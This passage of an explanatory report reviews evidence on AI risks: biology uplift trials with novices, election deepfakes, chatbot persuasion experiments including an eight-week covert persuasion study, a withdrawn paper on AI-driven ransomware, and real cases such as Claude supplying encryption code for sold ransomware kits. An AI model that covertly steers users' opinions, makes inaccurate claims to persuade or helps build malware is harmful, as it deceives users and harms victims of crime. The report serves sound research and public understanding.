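The forecasters also estimated the chance that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Among the 15 who had forecast the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

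A small fall is reasonable because the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and a trial of novices has little bearing on accidents or on attacks by trained people. The fall was also tiny compared with the forecasters' initial disagreement, when the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Their estimates were closer together the second time, but the trial's result may not be the only reason, because they had also seen one another's forecasts.

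The forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk would roughly double, to 0.7%, if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. They did not expect such a gain soon. Once they knew the 2025 result, their median forecast was that 7% of people with models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are cautious, and Parry and colleagues note that AI models' benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

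Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, found the result informative partly because it surprised most forecasters and partly because it helped establish how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, added that a future trial showing a gain of, say, 15 percentage points would now be much easier to interpret.

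### Did people use the models badly?

A trial like this measures how much help people get from a model, which may be less than the model can provide. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of cells or an unfamiliar machine is an obvious thing to ask about. The true figure may be lower, because the team could count images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Claude. Some participants barely used the models at all. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping them. Over the same period, the other group became more convinced that they were missing out.

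The trial offers little evidence that participants with better training in using AI would have done better. In cell culture, the only core task with enough successes to analyse, people who used the models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed. But participants decided for themselves how much to use the models. If those who were struggling asked the most questions, heavy use would be associated with failure even if the answers were helpful. Only a trial that randomly assigned some people to much more thorough training could show whether it improves results.

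Righetti raised a related concern, that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that software can make a model more capable by letting it plan and use other programs. The trial gave novices ordinary access to the models, so its result doesn't establish an upper limit on what the same models could do for someone with better tools.

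### When the model's advice was wrong

Some people thought the trial confirmed that tacit knowledge protects the public, and others thought the models weren't good enough yet. In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and RAND published evidence on this from the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, looks closely at the cloning task. Before doing any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and decide how to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer.

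In the original analysis, 60 people with models requested materials, 56 of them requested the correct ones, and only 12 made both plasmids. These figures overstate how many of the other 44 failed at the lab work, because many of the 56 had ordered several pieces of DNA that merely included the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method to join them.

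That left 29 people whose last attempt could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench was about 41% (12 out of 29), not 21% (12 out of 56). The models had often given wrong advice about the DNA, and a novice had little chance of noticing. The mid-2025 models also did badly on poorly worded questions, which beginners are especially likely to ask. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think a new trial could show greater uplift.

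Better advice alone could have produced a noticeable gain on the cloning task, where the models gave no uplift. If all 60 people had chosen the right DNA and method and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the group with models (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet-only group. This rough estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at bench work. Those 25 people would also still have had to pass the other two core tasks.

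The reanalysis weakens the claim that the trial showed hands-on skill to be the main barrier. It doesn't show that the barrier is low, since on these figures more than half of the people who had everything right on paper still failed at the bench. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors, all SecureBio scientists, argue against treating all such skill as one obstacle. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, and can learn to run a whole procedure in weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They believe the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

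The cell culture result supports their estimate for manual techniques, because most participants learned sterile work in a few weeks without a teacher. Their other evidence is weaker. They cite the thousands of students, including high-schoolers, who enter an international competition in engineering living things, but those students normally have supervisors who can tell them what went wrong, and someone working in secret does not. A model might partly replace a supervisor if its advice were reliable, but in 2025 it often wasn't.

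Nobody has yet shown whether the improvement in models' advice since then leads to better results in the laboratory. Active Site has said it intends to repeat the study, but no follow-up trial had appeared by early December 2026. The only large laboratory trial of novices is therefore still one that tested models their makers have since replaced several times.

### The pilot at Los Alamos

A much smaller trial also had trouble measuring uplift, but for nearly the opposite reason. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre in New Mexico, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet. They had about three days to put a gene into bacteria and get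 the bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Anyone who failed could try once more.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Chemical analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If o1 made no difference, chance would still produce a gap in its favour at least as large as the one in the first row about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the task easier for both groups and may have hidden some of the difference between them. Romero-Severson and colleagues reasonably called the results consistent with uplift and said that measuring it would require more participants.

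The researchers learned more from watching people's mistakes. In early tests they had used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, expecting novices to prefer spoken instructions. Volunteers found it distracting, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The written answers from o1 avoided this problem but were often so long that they slowed people down.

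They concluded from this experience that uplift studies shouldn't rely on significance tests, because people differ too much in ability and motivation. They would rather record each mistake in detail and find out how the model contributed to it. The reanalysis of Active Site's notebooks shows that such records can be valuable. But these records can't replace a comparison between large groups, because people without models make mistakes too, and only a comparison shows whether the models led to fewer mistakes. The differences between people are a reason to recruit more participants and assign them at random.

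Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since their own was too easy. But as Active Site's trial shows, when almost everyone fails, a study needs hundreds of participants to detect anything smaller than a very large effect. The Los Alamos team also recommends splitting a hard task into parts that people can attempt separately, which is a better solution because some of the parts will be of medium difficulty.

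### Novices or trained biologists

Even if the trial were repeated with better models, novices might be the wrong people to study. Someone with a biology degree can ask precise questions and recognise many bad answers, so they would benefit from an improved model sooner than a novice. If companies wait for novices to succeed in a trial before they worry, they may react years after models became useful to trained people. Past attackers have included trained people. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists among its members, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

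The best argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one adult in a million would carry out a biological attack if they could. A country with 250 million adults and 500,000 trained biologists would have about 250 willing novices but, on average, only half a willing biologist. Biologists would then be the greater danger only if each was more than 500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That is plausible, because a novice's chance of completing every step of an attack may be close to zero. But with so many more willing novices, a model that gave them even a small chance of success could add more danger than one that greatly helped experts.

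So the answer depends on each kind of person's chance of success and how much a model changes it, and both numbers are unknown. The Active Site trial gives little information about trained people. The team found no significant difference in the models' effect on cell culture between participants with more and less prior biology experience. But the average participant scored less than 5 out of 30 for experience, so the team was comparing beginners with slightly more experienced beginners.

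Hong and colleagues suggest that expertise may explain why their result differs from reports of AI speeding up the work of trained researchers, who can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Zhang and colleagues found that novices can gain a great deal on computer-based tasks, but in such tasks a correct answer counts as success even if the person couldn't have acted on it. Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview showed a significant gain among biologists with doctorates, though it also involved no laboratory work and every protocol contained critical errors.

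The obvious next step would be a laboratory trial with trained biologists. Righetti has called for researchers to start piloting studies of expert uplift, but warns that they will be substantially harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define for new research than for a standard procedure, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also vary in skill far more than novices do, so a small trial could easily put the better biologists in one group by chance. Researchers could avoid this by having each person do one task with a model and a comparable task without it, in random order, so that each biologist's results are compared only with their own.

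## Election deepfakes and chatbot persuasion

Elections, unlike biological attacks, take place on known dates, so people can soon check forecasts about them. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024) ranked false information as the most severe risk the world faced over the next two years, based on a survey of more than 1,400 experts, policymakers and industry leaders. The ranking covered false information of every kind, but the Forum attributed the growing concern largely to AI's potential to "flood global information systems with false narratives". Almost three billion people were due to vote, and the Forum expected false information to be "one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process".

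Much of the alarm concerned deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, audio or video of things that never happened. A survey ranking gives no probabilities and doesn't define the harm, so no election could prove it wrong. The more specific forecast that voters would face very large numbers of deceptive deepfakes was easier to check because journalists and researchers had started counting them.

### Why misinformation researchers expected less

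Some specialists had already disputed the forecast. *Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. It examined three common arguments: that AI would make false content more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader.

They replied that more false content does not mean that people will see more of it. The internet already has far more misinformation than anyone reads, and the average user sees very little of it. A small group of very active users makes up most of the audience, and they tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. These people can already find stories that suit their views, so demand limits the spread of misinformation more than supply does.

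Simon and colleagues pointed out that Photoshop had let people make convincing fakes for decades, and that AI would help honest journalists too. People see much more reliable content than misinformation, so for misinformation to outweigh reliable content, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content. AI can write a different message for each voter, but it doesn't make reaching them cheaper. Political advertising has small effects, whether or not campaigns target it.

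The argument about demand is strongest for people who look for misinformation and weaker for fakes that reach people uninvited, such as a recorded phone call. Simon and colleagues acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies. In a footnote, they set aside the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people and then mislead them, calling it "entirely speculative". During the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay repeated in *Generative AI and elections* that the concerns were overblown.

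### Seventy-eight known cases

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analysed all 78 entries on WIRED's public list of known uses of AI in the 2024 elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some were parodies. In California, a candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI newsreaders to avoid government retaliation. Chatbots' wrong answers to voters' questions also counted as non-deceptive. The essay first stated that most of the uses were not deceptive, but Kapoor and Narayanan later corrected this to half.

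Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases without AI, for example by hiring a video editor, a Photoshop expert or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. The best-known fake was a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. They argued that a human impersonator could have recorded it about as easily. They were assessing marginal risk, in this case the risk AI adds beyond traditional editing, as Kapoor and other colleagues had done for open models earlier that year.

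The estimates are good evidence that AI was not essential to these particular fakes, but weaker evidence about volume, because 10,000 different fakes at $300 each would cost $3 million without AI and very little with it. On volume, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that demand limits the spread of misinformation. Both are computer scientists, so they know how people make fakes, but this argument depends on research in political science and psychology. Simon and colleagues, who specialise in misinformation, had already reached the same conclusion.

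A list of known cases also leaves out any fake that nobody recognised, and the most convincing fakes are the most likely to be missing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that the WIRED list might have many gaps, and noted that the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, had compiled a list of similar length, with 133 entries. But both lists include only fakes that someone spotted, so their similar length can't show how many went unnoticed.

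They also cited counts of "cheap fakes", which people make without AI, for example by slowing down a recording or cutting a word out of a speech. Cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI-generated content in one collection of misinformation about the US election, and more than 20 times as common as deepfakes in Bangladesh. Fact-checkers may find crude edits easier to identify, which would exaggerate these ratios. Still, if there had been enough AI fakes to change elections in many countries, there would probably be more than a few dozen known deceptive cases. The forecast of a huge wave of deepfakes was wrong, although the lists can't rule out that a single fake changed a result.

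### Fakes that nobody tries to hide

Interviews with people who make political content suggest another reason why deceptive fakes were rare. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. The interviewees in Taiwan were fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who work against online manipulation. Those in India also included influencers, advertisers and political consultants who create content.

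Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, with a watermark or a cartoonish style. One consultant said his team deliberately made an image of a candidate look unreal because viewers who understood the message didn't care whether the picture was genuine. Creators also feared defamation cases and losing future work. The founder of a marketing firm said his industry was so small that clients would stop hiring him if they learned of anything shady.

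Daepp and colleagues sorted AI portrayals of politicians into four types and reserved the word "deepfake" for one of them.

| | Obviously AI | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Flattering** | "Soft fake", such as a candidate's cloned voice singing | "Auth fake", authorised by the candidate, such as a speech dubbed into another language |
| **Hostile** | "Deep roast", such as rivals' faces swapped into a comic film scene | "Deepfake", such as a speech altered to add a controversial remark |

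Daepp and colleagues disagreed with both earlier sets of sceptics about what had limited deepfakes. They found little sign that cost, quality or distribution stopped well-funded groups. Indian campaigns could pay influencers, buy posts from content farms or message voters directly. Legal and reputational risks mattered more. This would explain why AI-generated sexual images and scam advertisements spread widely while political deepfakes did not, since scammers are already breaking the law and have no reputation to protect.

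The explanation fits local campaigns better than foreign governments or anonymous networks, which have less to fear from a court or a client. In Taiwan, interviewees described AI-written variations of the same message that made coordinated posting harder to detect, and accounts that argued fluently in several languages. A database of fake videos would miss most of this activity. The interviews are also biased, since people willing to discuss their work with researchers are probably more open about using AI than people who use it to deceive. The team also didn't interview any creators in Taiwan.

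### From fake images to conversation

By 2025 many researchers had turned to a different claim, that a chatbot could change people's votes by arguing with them. Simon and colleagues had set aside a similar possibility two years earlier. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested the new claim and appeared in *Nature*, which also published the referees' reports. Two of the referees, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, study political communication at the University of Amsterdam. They objected that the draft opened with warnings about harm to democracy that better suited a flood of false content than the one-to-one conversations it tested. In response, Lin and colleagues focused the paper on persuasion and gave less emphasis to misinformation.

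In the main experiment of one study, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100 before the 2024 election. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of the two, and gave a new rating. The conversations moved preferences by about 2 to 3 points towards the chatbot's candidate, and stated vote choice by about 2 percentage points. The effects were larger where opinions were less settled or the campaign less familiar. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, support moved by 10 to 23 points, depending on the group. In experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, about 10% of people who had planned to vote against the chatbot's candidate changed their stated choice.

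*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger experiments, with 76,977 UK adults. Each person discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for an average of nine minutes. The researchers then compared their opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Neither team compared its chatbots with a human persuader in the same experiment. Chen, Kalla and colleagues did so in two experiments with about 10,400 Americans, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). In the first, some participants talked to a version of Claude that argued for letting unauthorised immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, and a control group watched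 an unrelated video.

| Experiment | Participants | Immediate effect of the chatbot | Share of the effect that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK issues | 76,977 | About 9 to 12 points for the leading models | 36–42% after a month (GPT-4o) |
| Lin and colleagues, US presidential election | 2,306 | 2 to 3 points | About a third after more than a month |
| Chen and colleagues, college fees | 5,198 | Supporters rose by about 13 percentage points | 57% after five weeks |

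The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the first two give average movement on a 100-point scale and the third gives the change in the share of people who agreed. The 57% comes from a separate five-point scale of support for immigrants' benefits. But all three experiments found that a single conversation had a measurable effect weeks later, which is evidence against the view that persuasion is too difficult for AI to matter.

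Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the *Nature* article, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point and suggested that AI persuasion has much larger effects. But when Chen and colleagues compared the two formats directly, the teacher's video was as persuasive as the chatbot, both immediately and five weeks later. In their second experiment, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were as persuasive as a newer chatbot, or slightly more so. Since ordinary videos also have large effects in these surveys, part of the difference between 13 points and less than one probably comes from the survey setting and from asking about a policy instead of a vote.

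### More facts, and more errors

The experiments also tested the older claim about personalisation, and the results mostly supported the sceptics. In the UK experiments, giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points to its effect. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots not to personalise their arguments and found that this did not make them significantly less persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

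Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, but Hackenburg and colleagues did in their UK experiments. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 for a 200-word message written by the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged that smaller studies had found no such advantage. Their larger sample makes their result the stronger evidence, at least for people who agree to have the conversation.

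The most effective instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. Its average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. When Lin and colleagues told chatbots in Canada and Poland not to use facts, the chatbots became much less persuasive.

Further training also made chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose among at least 12 replies the chatbot wrote at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of a leading commercial model from August 2024. Using ten times as much computing power to build a model added only 1.6 points on average. Developers who can't afford the largest models can therefore still build persuasive chatbots.

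Chatbots often became less accurate as they became more persuasive. An automated fact-checker, which the team had tested against professionals, rated 81% of claims across the UK conversations as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the instructions emphasised facts and 78% when they didn't. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move opinions by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed. They also estimated that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stick to facts.

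The errors may not be what persuades people. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, an author of both studies, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A model that makes more claims will also make more false ones. To test whether false claims persuade, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too small a change to show much about the effect of false claims.

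### Paid participants and real voters

The main objection to all these experiments is that the participants had agreed to take part and were paid for their time. A referee of the *Nature* article pointed out that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments, while voters in a campaign are distracted, cynical or unwilling to talk. Lin and colleagues accepted this and added a passage saying that it would be a major challenge to get voters to engage with a chatbot, especially the opponents on whom it works best, and that its effect in a real campaign remained to be seen. They still maintained that such chatbots could meaningfully influence elections if deployed on a large scale.

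Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could have stopped after two exchanges with the chatbot and still been paid, but they continued for seven on average. This shows that people can find a political argument with a chatbot engaging once they have begun, though not that they would begin one outside a survey. The researchers described this as perhaps the most important limit on their results.

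Chen and colleagues designed their method to account for the objection, using a standard distinction in political science between receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance. Suppose a hypothetical campaign wants to reach a million voters. If 1% of them talk to its chatbot and 10% of those change their minds, the campaign gains 1,000 supporters. If an advertisement reaches half the voters and persuades only 1% of those, it gains 5,000.

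Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But they judged traditional campaigning much easier to scale, and concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion. Open Philanthropy, the foundation whose motives the pseudonymous critic of the 2023 virus studies had questioned, paid for this largely reassuring research.

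Campaigns that use chatbots may also annoy people. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in the US and UK, asked to imagine being approached by a campaigner or a chatbot, reacted more negatively when the approach used AI and when it was meant to persuade them. These reactions are only a rough guide to what people would do if a chatbot really contacted them.

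Another gap is that Lin and colleagues measured stated opinions, not behaviour such as voting. To avoid influencing the elections they studied, they told participants the experiment's purpose before polling day. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI can influence what people do as well as what they say, but this doesn't answer the objection about who starts the conversation.

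### Eight weeks during the 2026 campaign

A better test of that objection took place in the months before the 2026 US midterm elections. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, wanted to know what would happen if an AI company secretly used its chatbot to change users' opinions. They built a general-purpose assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

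- **Stealth:** for eight weeks, the assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- **Control:** the assistant had no such instruction.
- **Single conversation:** the assistant had no such instruction, but at the end these people had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income inside a survey.

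The researchers chose basic income because most people had no firm opinion about it and it could come up in everyday talk about jobs or money. They expected both factors to make persuasion easier.

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in views, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

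A standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary, so a change of 0.034 standard deviations is tiny. The 95% confidence interval, which runs from zero to 0.069, rules out a large average effect under these conditions. The result is therefore much more informative than the small biology trials that found no significant difference.

The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app for all three groups, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. But low exposure can't fully explain the small effect. If the effect came entirely from the 60% who saw a mention, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The assistant could raise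 basic income only in passing, at most once in a conversation, whereas the survey chatbot argued about nothing else.

Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk from chatbots, because a company can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The evidence supports this conclusion for a company that tries to slip its opinions into unrelated conversations, but supports it less for slanted answers on subjects that users raise themselves. In an earlier part of the same study, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which either gave a balanced view or secretly favoured social media. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

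The experiment ended about a month before the midterms and did not measure votes, so it can't show whether AI affected any result. The much smaller effects that Lin and colleagues found in the US presidential race suggest that opinions of well-known candidates would be harder to change than opinions of basic income. A chatbot used by millions of people could still decide a very close vote by shifting opinion an average of one point, but the estimate for the monthly payment is too uncertain to distinguish one point from none. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when people start the open conversation themselves by asking a chatbot how to vote.

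## The withdrawn paper on AI-driven ransomware

In April 2025, the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83% of 2,811 ransomware attacks to criminal groups that used AI, but its method could not support that figure. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. Two of the four authors belonged to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research programme at MIT's business school. The other two worked for Safe Security, which sells AI-based software for estimating a company's cyber risk. MIT took the paper down at the end of October, after security specialists ridiculed it.

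### How an attack came to count as AI-driven

Anyone can reconstruct the figure from the paper's tables. Siegel and colleagues labelled eight ransomware groups as AI users, added up all of those groups' attacks in 2024, and divided by the total of 2,811 attacks. They gave no evidence on whether the individual attacks used AI.

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Source cited beside the group's name |
|---|---|---|
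| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of stopping an infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page about one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's report on the group's alleged use of AI |
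| **Counted as AI-driven** | **2,272** | |
| Play | 340 | Not counted |
| Medusa | 199 | Not counted |
| **Total** | **2,811** | |

The four advisories come from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. None mentions AI, according to Gooding (2025) in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*. The groups they describe account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or three quarters. The page on Akira is at best a forecast about the year after the attacks in the table. Only FunkSec, which carried out less than 3% of the 2,811 attacks, has a source whose title connects the group's existing work with AI.

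The total also covers only ten groups, so 80.83% can't be a share of all ransomware attacks. Elsewhere, the paper attributed almost 80% of all attacks to these ten. If that is right, the eight groups labelled as AI users carried out about 65% of all attacks. The table is headed as a list of "AI associated" groups, which would make the AI share of the table's total 100%. The paper doesn't explain why Play and Medusa appear under that heading but not in the AI count.

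Even good evidence that a group used AI would not show that it used AI in a particular attack. Many ransomware groups rent their software to affiliates, who carry out the break-ins in their own ways. One affiliate might ask a chatbot to write a deceptive email, while another buys a stolen password and uses no AI. Suppose each of the eight groups had used AI in one attack out of twenty. About 4% of the 2,811 attacks would then have involved AI, but the paper's method would still give 80.83%. It would give the same figure if AI had run all of the eight groups' attacks from start to finish.

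### What the specialists objected to

The best-known critic was Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks ransomware groups. He called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and objected that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major group as using AI, which he said was untrue of the many groups he monitors. Outsiders can check his complaint about the citations, though not his monitoring. For example, the paper cited CISA for its claim that the REvil group used AI to set its ransom demands. Beaumont replied that CISA had never said so, and that REvil was operating before the boom in generative AI.

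He also mocked the inclusion of Emotet, a program that criminals used to install other malware and that the authorities had dismantled years earlier. Removing Emotet would not change the percentage, because Siegel and colleagues credited it only with "AI-like features" and did not count it among the 2,811 attacks. But its inclusion shows how loosely they used the term "AI". They described WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as AI-powered. They also presented switching off antivirus software and encrypting files at weekends as examples of AI making decisions, although ordinary scripts and human criminals do both.

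Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping WannaCry, agreed with Beaumont. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, he burst out laughing at the paper's title and laughed even harder at its methodology. He also worried that such work undermines public understanding of ransomware.

Gooding compared the paper with reports by organisations that study real break-ins. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found criminals using AI to write deceptive emails, clone voices and search data for valuable targets. The only malware it knew of that used AI to write code or choose which files to encrypt first had been made by researchers as demonstrations. Verizon's 2025 review of data breaches showed that attackers still got in mainly through stolen passwords and software flaws, and it contained no evidence of AI running ransomware attacks. Data from the security companies Mandiant and Sophos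 were consistent with these findings.

Beaumont wrote that he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and dozens of people in the industry responded similarly. These reports are better evidence against AI-run attacks than against attacks in which AI merely helped. If AI had been running four attacks in five, it is very unlikely that all of them would have missed it. But investigators normally see the victim's network and not the attacker's computer, so they may have no way to tell that a chatbot wrote an email or a piece of code. They also can't tell from a stolen password whether AI helped to steal it. Their experience therefore can't show that there were no AI-run attacks, or how often criminals used AI in the background.

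### The company's interest in the result

The front page of the paper listed two authors as Safe Security staff, one of them a co-founder. The paper ended by urging companies to use AI to manage cyber risk, which is what Safe Security sells, and cited the company's blog in support. Gooding also pointed out that companies pay to belong to the MIT programme and collaborate on its working papers. Readers who saw MIT's name could easily have assumed that independent academics had reviewed the work. Techzine reported another possible conflict of interest: two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration.

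In the reply that TechRadar quoted, lead author Michael Siegel did not address the company's role. He said the authors were working on an updated version in response to recent comments. He said their main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare now.

That is much weaker than the executive summary's claim that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", but the paper's figures don't support even the weaker claim. They include attacks by the same ten groups in 2023, and the same method gives 2,262 out of 2,751 for that year, or 82%. By this measure, AI's share fell slightly in 2024. The measure is too poor to show that AI use really fell, but it doesn't show an increase either. Siegel may still be right about the trend, for which there is better evidence elsewhere.

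The case against the figure is based on the paper's own tables and footnotes and does not depend on the authors' commercial interests.

### Six months of repetition

The paper is dated 10 April 2025. On 21 May, Stuart Madnick, who directs Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan with Siegel, told a members' conference that 80% of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven. The programme's summary of the event, *AI and Cybersecurity*, repeated the claim without qualification. The Safe Security co-founder spoke on a panel the same day.

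The figure reached a wider audience through MIT Sloan's website, which ran an article headlined "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. On 11 September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" the 2,272 attacks and that the statistic rested on comprehensive, real-world data. Dataconomy (2025) also covered the claim. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* predicted that AI's share would rise further. The same reporter later wrote TechRadar's story about the withdrawal.

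As with the 40,000 predicted toxic molecules, the coverage dropped a qualification. The body of the paper attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", but the headlines said that AI powered the attacks. This error was already in the paper's executive summary and subtitle.

Gooding's account of the criticism appeared on 30 October, and by the next day MIT had taken the paper offline. A note in its place said the authors were updating it after "some recent reviews". MIT Sloan also gave its article a more neutral title and removed the statistic. The rewritten article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, still warns that criminals regularly use AI and recommends the same three kinds of defence.

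There is no sign of a revised paper. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025), which covers the last quarter of that year, lists the programme's recent research but mentions neither the withdrawal nor a new version. In May 2026, Church's article still carried a note that the paper "is being updated".

### Ransomware attacks that did use AI

There were real cases by the end of 2025. Okoone's *AI is orchestrating full-scale cyberattacks, transforming ransomware operations* describes a UK-based seller, identified as GTG-5004, who built ransomware kits with Claude and sold them for $400 to $1,200. The seller reportedly lacked the skill to write the encryption, and Claude supplied it. According to TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026), the security company Malwarebytes concluded that people still carried out most intrusions manually in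 2025, but that the year also brought the first confirmed attacks orchestrated by AI. Such attacks need not involve ransomware. Anthropic, for instance, reported an AI-run espionage campaign.

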